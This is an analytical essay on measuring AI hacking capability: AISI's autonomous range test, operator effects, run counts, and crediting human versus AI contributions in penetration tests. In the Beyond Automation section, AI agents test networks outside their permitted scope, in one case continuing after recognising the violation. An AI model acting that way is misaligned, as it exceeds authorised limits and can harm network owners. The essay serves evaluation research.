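Several of the conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. The network had automated security controls, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to search but also removed some possible ways in. The models had no internet access, which can only have made the task harder.

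A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI described their position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with an existing foothold separately.

### What "without human help" covers

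The AI Security Institute concludes that the models could compromise the network "without human help". This is a strong claim, and the test's design supports it for what happened during the runs. The models received a goal, and no person chose their steps, typed their commands or corrected their mistakes. The models also had no assurance that a route existed, because Zero Energy's builders had tried not to leave one. Most tests give that assurance without anyone noticing, since a CTF player, for example, knows that the designer has left a solution somewhere.

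The phrase does not cover the starting position. People accidentally put the models inside the network, and getting inside is normally part of an attack. Thesis9 reports that AISI sees the result as evidence that the models can carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. That description fits what the models did after the start better than the initial break-in, which the test did not properly measure. The error made Zero Energy's starting point more like that of AISI's older ranges, which the institute deliberately begins at initial network access.

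The error does not explain the success, however. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the extra access was evidently not enough to make the task easy.

People may still have affected which models passed "without human help". AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, all of which people decide. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing the range shows that a model can do at least this much, while failing may show only that the setup did not suit the model.

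### Are autonomous runs free of human influence?

Wang and colleagues argue that human involvement hinders rigorous evaluation because it is difficult to standardise and leads to inconsistent assessments. The history of the operator rules supports this. A critic could reply that autonomous evaluation still relies on human judgement but makes it less visible. People write the prompt, decide what the planner can see, set the budget and discard runs they think should not count. CheckMate even contains advice on using tools. On this view, an autonomous score still reflects both the model and the choices of the people who built its harness.

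Evaluators still influence a run when software carries out the model's actions, but they do so through settings such as the prompt and the turn limit, which are fixed beforehand and apply equally to every run. These settings don't depend on which operator is on duty or whether that person has noticed a promising line in the output. Because they exist as text or code, the evaluators can publish them and someone else can change one to see what happens, which isn't possible with an operator's hunch.

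This defence works best for choices made before the run. Whether a run is still progressing and whether a transcript proves success remain individual judgements. Lovelace and colleagues say that independent scoring would strengthen future evaluations. The code can also change between runs, as it did when they repaired their two defects, so "the same for every run" is true only within one version of the harness.

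Giving every model the same prompt and budget can also put some models at a disadvantage. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, and a budget that is ample for a fast model may be too small for a slow one. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed different prompting, giving it the same prompt as the Astra models would understate what it could do.

Errors are also harder to detect by repetition when the influence is fixed, because a mistake in the setup affects every run alike. If two operators handle a broken command differently, their results may disagree, which is a sign that something went wrong. All 23 successful runs on Zero Energy began with the extra access, so their agreement is no evidence of how often the models would have got in from outside.

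## Whether the result can be repeated

Researchers can repeat a hacking evaluation in three ways. They can rerun the same materials, as AISI did when it gave GPT-6.2 Astra twelve runs at Zero Energy. They can repeat the study with new operators who follow the same written rules. Or they can choose new targets and check whether a conclusion, such as one model being better than another, still holds.

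A result may pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a model got lucky once, reruns will usually reveal it. If the score depended on an unusually helpful operator, that operator could keep repeating it, and it would drop only when someone else took over. If the model happened to know a trick that suited one machine, it could score just as well with a different operator and then fail on the next target.

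Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell why a repeated evaluation gives a different result. When Isozaki and colleagues adapted the 2023 PentestGPT method, they changed the operators, the rules, the machines and the models, so the gap between their scores and the earlier ones has at least four possible causes. They made their benchmark easier to rerun by using only VulnHub machines, which anyone can download free. The 2023 study also used retired HackTheBox machines, which are behind a paywall.

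### Four sources of variation

If a model breaks into a machine in one run and fails in the next, the cause could be chance in the model's output, something in the environment, the operator, or the way that operator works with that particular model.

Language models generate text partly at random, and an attack involves many of these random choices. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who reran a scan on unchanged code with an unchanged model and got different numbers of findings. It also shows that if a run contains L random decisions, each with a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, the probability that two runs take exactly the same path is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99, that is at most 37% for 100 decisions and under 1% for 500. Results vary less than paths do, because different paths can lead to the same password.

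The environment includes the target, the network and the servers that run the model. In their 2025 review, Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that works only some of the time and can crash the machine. A model could issue the same commands in two runs and succeed in only one.

The operator matters if one person gets better results than another whichever model they work with. There is also an interaction if an operator helps one model more than another. Take two of the invented operators from the port-scan example. Ana types every command as written, while Ben corrects options that have changed their names. Model A writes up-to-date commands, and model B plans better but often uses old options. Their success rates might look like this:

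| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% |
| Ben | 65% | 70% |

Ben's average is 17.5 points higher than Ana's, which is the operator effect. Model A leads by 20 points with Ana but trails by 5 with Ben, which is the interaction.

With Ana as the only operator, a study could run each model a thousand times and measure model A's 20-point lead very precisely. But her habits would affect both models' averages, and nobody could separate that effect from the models' ability without a second operator to compare her with. Her runs could show how much results vary between attempts, but not between operators. Adding a second operator would make that comparison possible, though two people are a poor guide to operators in general.

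Factories have the same problem when several operators measure the same parts. JMP, which makes statistics software, describes the standard solution, which is to choose several operators at random and have each measure every part several times. In a hacking study, the models would take the place of the parts. Engineers call the variation within one operator's measurements "repeatability" and the variation between operators "reproducibility", so a study with one operator can measure only repeatability.

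### Why twenty runs may count as seven

Runs by the same operator tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a run by someone new. A standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent runs:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per operator, and r is the correlation between two runs by the same operator. For one model on one target, r is the share of the variation that comes from the operator, including the interaction. If r is 0, operators make no difference and every run counts in full, while if r is 1, all of an operator's runs end the same way and together count as one run.

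The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the runs are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one run divided by n. If each run has correlation r with m − 1 others, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, which has the same effect as having fewer independent runs.

Suppose two operators do ten runs each and r is 0.2. The effective sample size is 20 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 20 ÷ 2.8, or about 7. If 12 of the 20 runs succeed, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 11 if the runs were independent. Further runs by the same two operators would help little, because at this value of r the effective sample size cannot exceed 10, however many runs they do.

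The table shows what 20 runs are worth when different numbers of operators share them.

| Operators | Runs each | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 17.4 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and no penetration-testing study appears to have measured r. Measuring it would require several operators to each make several runs with the same model against the same target. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu and colleagues had 20 people each make one run with the same model on identical copies of a network. That design is the bottom row of the table. It is the best way to estimate an average from 20 runs, but it can't provide an estimate of r because one run per person isn't enough to separate skill from luck.

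The differences between those participants were large. Two of them used about 500 million tokens each, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But the participants were free to steer the model. An operator who follows strict executor rules has much less influence, so r in an executor-only study could well be below 0.2.

Two papers report correlations similar to r, but neither can stand in for it because neither involves operators. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation, depending on the model and the difficulty level. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a related formula to calculate how reliably repeated runs distinguish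 agent configurations.

### The 400-run study

Large samples are practical when software carries out the attacks. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026), the independent researcher Galip Erdem gave each of four models 100 autonomous runs. The target was a cloud server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a site's database queries), a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. The prompt named the tools to use and the phases of the attack, and each run could last up to 25 rounds.

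| Services exploited | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | qwen2.5-coder:14b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| One | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 7 | 2 | 38 | 36 |
| All three | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |

The models varied in both how they attacked and how far they got. GPT-4o-mini went through the phases in 98 different sequences in its 100 runs, even though the prompt suggested an order. A small sample could easily have given a misleading estimate of its success rate. A model with a true success rate of 56% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least four times in five independent runs and a 12% chance of succeeding at most once.

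Erdem compared the models in pairs, mainly with chi-squared tests for success rates and Mann-Whitney tests for quantities such as the number of rounds. A few of the 37 tests would probably look significant by chance, so Erdem applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Gemini's lead over qwen on SQL injection, 92% to 44%, remained clearly significant (adjusted p < 0.001). Qwen listed the file server's contents in 79% of runs and Claude in 61%, a difference that looked significant on its own (p = 0.009) but not after the correction (adjusted p = 0.052).

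Erdem released all 400 logs, along with the harness, the analysis code and the files for building the target. While checking the logs, Erdem had already found a serious mistake in an earlier draft, which counted 91 error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers as refusals by Claude. These were the only "refusals" behind the draft's claim that Claude refused in 42% of its runs. The harness also ended a run if one of these errors came after the first two rounds, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

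The published counts imply that 58 of Claude's runs had no server errors and that every one of those runs exploited all three services. Its 61% success rate therefore mostly reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were that night. Someone who reran the study on a quieter night might get close to 100% and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

The server errors also came in clusters. Claude succeeded at SQL injection in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Runs made during the same busy hour resemble each other, as do runs with the same operator, so 100 autonomous runs can also provide less information than 100 independent ones.

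Claude also ran at a higher temperature, which controls how random the output is, than Erdem intended. Every model was meant to run at 0.3, but the harness omitted the setting for Claude, which ran at the default of 1.0. Anthropic warns that its models are not fully deterministic even at zero, so a lower temperature would not have made the runs identical. The three cloud models received only about the last five exchanges of a run, while qwen, which ran locally, received all of them. This may be why qwen often tried the stolen credentials on the remote login and Claude and Gemini never did.

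All 400 runs attacked the same design of target, so they are good evidence about what happens on a rerun and no evidence about new targets. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that shows the cost of this choice:

variance of the average score = B ÷ k + W ÷ (k × t)

B is the variance between tasks, W is the variance between runs at the same task, k is the number of tasks, and t is the number of runs at each. Extra runs at each task reduce only the error that comes from W. In their example, where B is five times W, dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among ten. Erdem's design used only one task (k = 1), which suits a study of consistency but would be a poor way to rank models on hacking in general.

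The harness can also affect how consistent the results are. Wang and colleagues ran each task three times and counted how often a system succeeded in all three. CheckMate, their system with a conventional planner, did so 100% of the time, and Claude Code did so 75% of the time. CheckMate's costs also varied much less from run to run. Three attempts are a fairly easy test of consistency, though, since a system that succeeds in 90% of attempts will succeed in all three 73% of the time.

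### What other studies report and release

Samples as large as Erdem's are rare. The papers Happe and Cito reviewed mostly had one to six runs per model, with a median of five, and one had ten. Only half gave a limit on how long a run could last. For three of the benchmarks that researchers built themselves, the papers described the weaknesses so roughly that others would struggle to rebuild them.

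Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs, while Erdem recommends at least 30 for each model and target. Five runs may be enough to show that a model can sometimes complete a task, but they provide little information about how often. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from 23% to 88%. When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way with 30 runs and about 10 with 100.

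Five of the reviewed papers used PentestGPT as the baseline for judging a new system. Happe and Cito warn that a baseline like this can add randomness from the person using it to the randomness of the software. If the new system beats PentestGPT by a few points, the cause may be that PentestGPT had a less helpful operator.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a later replication report, shows how much work it takes to share the "same materials". It describes tests of five model configurations on a practice company network with five Windows machines. Happe and Cito released the attack software, a ready-made attacker machine, the logs and the scripts that produced their tables. Anyone can repeat the analysis from the logs without a network connection or access to the models.

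Repeating the attacks themselves takes more effort. Happe and Cito could not supply the practice network ready-made because the trial licences for Windows expire after 180 days. Others have to build it, which takes two to three hours on a computer with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. The report gives the exact version of the network, but Happe and Cito had to leave out one component because Microsoft no longer offered it for download. They also advise rebuilding the network after every run, since the agent's attacks damage it.

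Happe and Cito gave each configuration six two-hour runs. They chose this number by adding runs to each configuration until two in a row produced no new compromised accounts or promising leads, then using the largest number that any configuration had needed. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but six runs are too few to estimate how reliably it does it.

### Why operator studies stay small

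An operator would have made either study much slower. Erdem's runs contain over 6,000 rounds of commands and output. If an operator needed two minutes for each round, the work would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. The software finished within 60 hours, counting nights.

People also cost more than models. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan (about $150) for an eight-hour session, and using the model cost only about 5% of that. The 20 assisted runs took 160 hours of testing. Isozaki and colleagues limited the number of attempts at each task because their method needed so much human involvement.

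Measuring r would be especially time-consuming. If ten operators each made five runs with each of two models, the study would need 100 runs, or 800 hours at eight hours a run. Evaluators could reduce this to 50 hours by using easy machines that take half an hour per run, but operators may have fewer chances to differ on an easy machine.

When evaluators can do only a fixed number of runs, they should usually spread them over more operators, as the table of effective sample sizes shows. But every new operator has to learn the rules, and beginners may make mistakes that an experienced operator would not.

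### Why autonomous runs can become impossible to repeat

A team that has the original harness and target may still not be able to get the original model. Nobody can rerun the Bard sessions from 2023, because Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, and Erdem warns that users may not see updates to its weights or safety training. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, although the best ones are some months behind the best closed models.

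Model providers' safety filters are a particular problem for hacking research. Happe and Cito met no refusals in their enterprise-network tests, and Erdem's logs contained none. But Lovelace and colleagues needed approved access to get past Anthropic's restrictions in 2026, and a team that reran their study without it might get a much lower score from the same model. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it rarely interrupted authorised tests on safety grounds. If the provider tightened its filters, anyone repeating the study through its service would lose that advantage.

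Harnesses also change. Happe and Cito archived the version that produced their results and kept developing a separate public one. The public version has better scripts for analysing the old logs, but a team that used it to generate new runs might be testing a different system.

Public targets make a study easier to rerun at first, but later models may have trained on the solutions and so score higher without being better at hacking. Happe and Cito recommend changing usernames, passwords and file paths each time someone builds the target. They also suggest adding canaries, unique strings that help researchers detect whether a model has trained on the material.

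Yu and colleagues checked for leaks directly. They gave their model the target's entry address and exact name, then asked six questions about details they had withheld. The model reproduced none of the answers. This is some evidence against a leak, but during an attack a model might still recognise a familiar weakness that it could not describe when asked.

### What an operator study should record

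A team repeating the evaluation won't have the original operator, so it needs a detailed record of what that person did. The record should begin with the rules in force before the first run and give a date and reason for every later change. Otherwise, a new operator may follow a rule from the start that the original operator adopted only partway through.

A full transcript has four parts: what the model proposed, what the operator typed, what the target returned, and what the operator sent back to the model. A chat log contains only the first and last, so it may not show where the operator repaired a command or left out some of the output. Timestamps on each entry show how long the operator waited before giving up. When the operator uses graphical programs, a screen recording is also needed, and Yu and colleagues made one for every participant.

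A large archive can still be hard to check. Yu and colleagues kept 2,250 files from their 20 assisted participants, but the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several files. They recommend linking each claim to the actions and output that support it.

Operators should write down every deviation from the rules when it happens, along with the reason. They won't notice every deviation, so other people should also check the transcripts, ideally two people working separately so that the study can report how much they agree.

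The record should describe the operators' skill in enough detail for another team to find similar people. Yu and colleagues used CVs and project histories to sort participants into four levels, from practical project work to extensive professional experience. In an executor-only study, the record should also include whether the operator had seen the solution.

Evaluators can then test the record with a machine replay, in which a program sends the logged commands, in order, to a fresh copy of the target. The replay script in Happe and Cito's package only displays an old run on the screen, without executing anything. In their own evaluation, professional testers also repeated attacks against the network to check whether the attacks had worked.

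If a machine replay ends with the same access as the original run, the logged commands were enough to get it, and the operator did not mistake an error message for proof of access.

A failed replay is harder to interpret. A command may be missing from the log, but the fresh target may also have generated a new session code, or the attack may have depended on timing. Some attacks also fail by chance. If an attack works a quarter of the time, three replays will all fail 42% of the time, so evaluators should try several before they doubt the original result.

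Even a perfect replay confirms only that the commands work on that target. A command that the operator repaired, or picked from a list because they knew the answer, will work as well as one the model wrote and chose by itself. The replay also doesn't run the model, so it can't show whether the model would choose the same commands again, or would have chosen them given another operator's reports.

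## Who should be credited with a success

Replaying the logged commands can confirm that a break-in worked, but it can't show how much of the success to credit to the model and how much to the person who worked with it. To find that out, evaluators have to compare what the two achieved together with what each would have achieved alone.

### Three arms

The comparison needs three sets of runs at the same targets, which experimenters call arms. People work without AI in one arm, the model works without people in another, and they work together in the third. Let H, A and HA be the average results for the person alone, the model alone and both together. The result can be a success rate or a score, as long as the evaluators measure it the same way in every arm. Then:

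gain from the AI = HA − H

gain from the person = HA − A

interaction = HA − H − A

The interaction is positive if the pair achieves more than the sum of their separate results. It is negative if their abilities overlap, for example because both would have found the same weak password, or if one gets in the other's way. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so if a person and a model each succeed 80% of the time alone, the interaction can't be higher than −60 points, however well they work together.

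A study with only human-assisted runs measures HA and nothing else, so it can't calculate any of these quantities. Suppose a person and a model together break into 65% of the targets. That figure fits all of the following invented cases:

| | H | A | Gain from the AI | Gain from the person | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong person, weak model | 60% | 5% | +5 | +60 | 0 |
| Weak person, strong model | 5% | 60% | +60 | +5 | 0 |
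| Each needs the other | 10% | 10% | +55 | +55 | +45 |

More assisted runs would measure the 65% more precisely but would not help decide between the rows of the table. Comparing assisted runs with autonomous ones would show how much the person adds, and comparing them with unaided people would show how much the AI adds. Measuring the interaction between person and AI requires both autonomous runs and unaided people.

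*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used this design for programming tasks. Its 45 participants passed 18.89% of tasks alone and 31.11% with a coding assistant, while the assistant passed 0.67% by itself. Adding the AI to the person therefore raised the pass rate by about 12 percentage points, adding the person to the AI raised it by about 30, and the interaction was about 12.

In a fourth arm, which resembles executor-only runs, a researcher stepped in only when the procedure broke down and gave no help with the logic. The pass rate was 2.89%. The 2.2-point difference from the autonomous arm roughly measures how much these breakdowns had held the model back.

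Adding a person produced a large gain partly because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They accepted a task template only if the baseline assistant solved at most 5% of the tasks made from it and each of several other leading models solved at most 10%. The same people would have added less on tasks that the model could do alone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a task that needs collaboration with one model may not need it with a better one, and their models date from mid-2025.

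### Splitting the credit

The two gains can't serve as shares of the credit, because they don't generally add up to the result. In the last row of the invented table they come to 110 points for a success rate of 65%. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that do add up. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much the result rises as each arrives, and averages over every possible order. A person who arrives first adds H, and one who arrives second adds HA − A. With two contributors the shares are:

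person's share = ½ × [H + (HA − A)] = H + ½ × interaction

AI's share = ½ × [A + (HA − H)] = A + ½ × interaction

Each contributor gets credit for what it achieves alone, plus half of the interaction. In the last row of the invented table, the person and the model would each get 32.5 points.

The equal division of the interaction follows from four axioms, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out again for intellectual work:

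- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result.
- Nullity: a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: contributors who would always add the same amount get the same share.
- Additivity: the credit for two results combined is the sum of the credit for each.

Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity the hardest assumption to defend, because results can depend on each other. An evaluator who assumes additivity in a penetration test would work out the credit for each finding separately and then add up the shares, even if one finding made the next possible.

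They also assume that adding a contributor never lowers the result. That is doubtful in hacking, where a person can direct the model to an approach that fails or stop it too soon. The formula still produces numbers in such cases, but it can give a positive share to a person who made the model's result worse.

Even a split that satisfies the axioms can give people bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a creator who can either produce a small result alone and get all the credit, or choose a route on which someone else's work produces a much larger result and get none. A tester whose pay depended on their Shapley share might therefore prefer a minor attack of their own to a major one by the AI.

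### Forty testers and one agent

The 20 assisted testers in *Beyond Automation* were half of the experiment's participants. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people and paired those with similar penetration-testing experience, also considering their experience with AI. They randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model.

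Each tester had eight hours and a separate copy of the same company network. They knew only an entry address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. Some servers were in an outward-facing zone (a DMZ). The office, operations and core systems were on internal networks behind a firewall, so testers had to break into an outward-facing system before they could reach them.

Yu and colleagues' test had no flag to find, so they divided the participants' reports into separate findings and checked each one against the recordings. Two experts then rated the severity of each finding, from one point for information with no proven impact to eight for the complete takeover of a system. They agreed on 115 of the 128 distinct findings. The researchers also ran the same AI system once by itself, on the same network and with the same testing budget.

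| | Without AI (20 people) | With AI (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the highest score among the assisted testers was 135.

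The AI also changed where people looked. The assisted group made 58 findings that the unaided group did not, but missed 16 that the unaided group made, including a critical one. Two unaided testers reached the internal networks by attacking the gateway. No assisted tester got in that way, and only one tester's AI tried.

The formulas give very different answers for the two main measures:

| | Score | Reaching internal systems |
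|---|---|---|
| Gain from the AI (HA − H) | 65.95 − 26.75 = +39.20 | 0.65 − 0.15 = +0.50 |
| Gain from the person (HA − A) | 65.95 − 76 = −10.05 | 0.65 − 0 = +0.65 |
| Interaction (HA − H − A) | −36.80 | +0.50 |
| Person's Shapley share | 8.35 | 0.40 |
| AI's Shapley share | 57.60 | 0.25 |

Adding a person seems to have made the agent slightly worse at collecting points, but the person seems to have been essential for getting inside the company.

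The agent's choice of target explains part of the difference. It kept working on a web application called SeaCMS, where it made many valid findings but got no further into the network. One assisted tester, whom Yu and colleagues call A10, also started there. When the work stalled, A10 told the AI to go back to GoFinance, another application on the same network, and the AI later made progress into the internal systems. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached those systems, 12 got in through GoFinance.

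The score column also shows the problem with assuming that an extra contributor never hurts. The person's Shapley share is 8.35 even though the pair scored ten points less than the agent alone. The share is positive because people could score 26.75 without the AI, which reflects their skill, not their usefulness to this agent.

### What one agent run can support

The person's contribution is much less certain than the table suggests, because the agent ran only once. An agent that reaches the internal systems in half of its runs has a 50% chance of failing in any single run. After one failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's true success rate is 95%, so that rate is almost unknown.

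Let a be the agent's true success rate when it works alone. The person's share of the 0.65 is then 0.40 − a/2, and the AI's is 0.25 + a/2. The shares are equal if a is 15%, but an agent with that success rate would still fail a single run 85% of the time, so the experiment can't even establish which of the two deserves more credit. If a were 65%, the person would have added nothing to the agent's success rate, and the shares would be 0.075 for the person and 0.575 for the AI.

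Evaluators would need 19 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 15% or more with 95% confidence. The assisted testers each used about 50 yuan of model time on average. If each agent run had cost the same, 19 runs would have cost slightly less than one participant's fee.

The agent's score of 76 is equally uncertain. Testers assisted by the same model scored from 12 to 135. If the agent's runs vary even half as much, its true average could easily be below 65.95, in which case the person's contribution would be positive.

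The evidence for the gain from the AI is much stronger because it comes from 20 people in each arm. The difference in scores is significant (adjusted p < 0.001). For internal access, a Fisher's exact test that ignores the pairing gives p ≈ 0.003. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together make progress that is difficult for either alone. Their data support this for people alone, but a single run of the agent alone is not enough to support it for the AI.

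### Credit for the harm

The same subtractions apply to unwanted results. Yu and colleagues counted each operation against a forbidden machine and each scan of a forbidden network as one out-of-scope action. People averaged 0.4 of these actions without AI and 25.25 with it, while the agent alone made 73. On these figures, the AI added about 25 out-of-scope actions to a person's test, and the person removed about 48 from the agent's.

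Four assisted testers greatly raised the group's average. They made between 85 and 133 out-of-scope actions each, together 87% of the group's total, while the median was only 5.5. Even without those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 assisted testers went out of scope, compared with two of the 16 unaided ones.

It can be hard to decide who was responsible in an individual run. A14 asked the AI to test the connection to two permitted networks. The AI found a third and tested it without further instruction, so that test seems to be the AI's doing. In A03's run, the AI offered a forbidden network as one of several directions, and the tester selected it. The AI took this as permission and carried on after recognising that the network was outside the original scope.

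A full record of A03's run would show who proposed the action and who approved it. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on working with AI, points out that such a record can't settle who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm. Responsibility depends on what the tester had a duty to check, and evaluators have to decide that separately from what caused the action.

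### Steering, stopping and approving

Comparing the arms gives average contributions, but evaluators may also want to know whose contribution was decisive in a particular run. Yu and colleagues searched 277 AI logs and 20 screen recordings for points where people influenced the AI, and identified 1,131 interventions.

Two experts independently labelled what each intervention was meant to do. They also compared the AI's line of attack before the intervention with its actions between that intervention and the next, and recorded whether it had kept the same line, added a new one or switched to a different one. A third expert reviewed their disagreements, which the experts settled by discussion and majority vote.

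| Type of intervention | Number | Share of all interventions | Followed by a change of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the next step | 544 | 48.1% | 44.7% |
| Restricting or stopping | 243 | 21.5% | 45.7% |
| Supplying information | 196 | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Approving | 193 | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Asking for information or a check | 146 | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Correcting an error | 40 | 3.5% | 20.0% |

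The shares add up to more than 100% because one message could do several things. The AI stayed on its path after 65.3% of all interventions, switched paths after 31.0% and added a direction after 3.6%.

The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

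The two experts' agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.889 on the type of intervention but was 0.709 on whether the path changed. If both experts used the three path labels about as often as the final coding did, they would have agreed on 52% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.709 would then mean that they agreed on about 86% of cases and disagreed on roughly 160 interventions. This is respectable, but the experts were less consistent about what the AI did next than about what the person intended, and the AI's response matters more for assigning credit.

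The AI may also have changed path after a message for other reasons, for example because it was already about to give up on its target. In 54.3% of the interventions, it had stopped and was waiting for an answer, sometimes after listing the options itself. If a tester picks one of those options, the coding counts this as steering by the person, even though the idea came from the AI.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that readers of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it, even when the outcome is hidden from them. On this view, the 34.7% of interventions that preceded a change may have caused it, but that still has to be tested.

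### Why counting interventions fails

A simpler approach is to count human interventions and treat a low number as a sign that the model did most of the work. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Capabilities to Performance* for six AI systems on several kinds of penetration-testing task, and took fewer interventions to indicate more autonomous and reliable performance.

Counting interventions can give a misleading measure of independence, as one task in their own results shows. Every system failed at attacks that intercept traffic between two machines, yet their table lists no interventions for any of them. By the count alone, the models would be most independent on this task.

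In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the number of interventions rose with the score (a rank correlation of 0.70). Success creates more occasions to intervene, so the number of interventions is not a reliable measure of how much people contributed. The largest group of interventions (346) came after a tester had already gained some access and was trying to extend it, and testers who never got that far had fewer decisions to make.

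Counting also gives every message the same weight, so approving a routine scan counts as much as a message that changes the outcome. A12's AI reported that it had run out of ways to take control of a server. A12 told it to keep investigating and later to search more widely, and the AI then found another way in and reached internal systems. A13 got a similar report, accepted it and stopped trying to get further. One or two short messages may have decided whether each run succeeded.

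Total intervention counts show the same problem. A01 scored 126 with 27 interventions, while A19 scored slightly higher with about three times as many. In one message, A19 asked only why an attack was taking longer than expected. The AI then found the fault, changed its approach and eventually gained the highest level of control over an internal Windows machine.

An intervention count of zero shows that no person contributed during the run, though people may still have helped through the harness.

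### Replaying a run without the hint

A better test of a hint is to remove it and see what happens. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), defines the credit for an event in this way:

credit for an event = result of the run − result when someone deletes the event and reruns everything after it

To measure how much a hint helped in a hacking run, evaluators would restore the target, the attacking machine and the conversation to their state just before the hint. They would then let the model continue several times with the hint and several times without it. If the model breaks in on eight of ten continuations with the hint and two of ten without it, the hint raised the chance of success by 60 percentage points. If the model breaks in on eight of ten either way, the hint made no difference, even if it looked clever in the transcript.

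Evaluators still need to run the continuations with the hint, even though the original run succeeded. They would have chosen that run because it succeeded, and it may have been lucky. Treating it as proof that the hint always works would give the person too much credit.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this kind of control in a benchmark for AI systems that diagnose failures. A model picks one action in another agent's failed run and replaces it. The benchmark restores the state before that action and continues the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a diagnosis gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. Across 62 failed runs, the best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 points.

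The benchmark's tasks involve a simulated online shop, where software can restore every state exactly. Before changing anything, the benchmark repeats all the earlier actions and checks that each response matches the original character for character. A company network is much harder to restore because its open sessions, clocks and background programs may not resume in the same state.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored state can be wrong even when it looks right. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but in up to 20 of the 24 cases they did not match the original run, because the saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only for success would have missed the error. Evaluators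 should therefore first replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original step by step.

### When several hints matter

Removing one hint at a time can also mislead. Suppose a tester tells the AI to attack the application on port 8080 and later tells it to search the internal network from that machine. The AI would have done neither unprompted, so the run fails if either hint is removed. Each hint then appears to deserve full credit, and one break-in is counted as two successes. If two hints point to different routes and either would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, so both appear worthless.

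*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value to handle such combinations in failed agent runs. It estimates the result with different sets of steps held fixed and averages each step's effect. In a test on an artificial process where two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was irrelevant, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two causes and almost nothing to the third step. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but the process had only three steps and involved no real tools.

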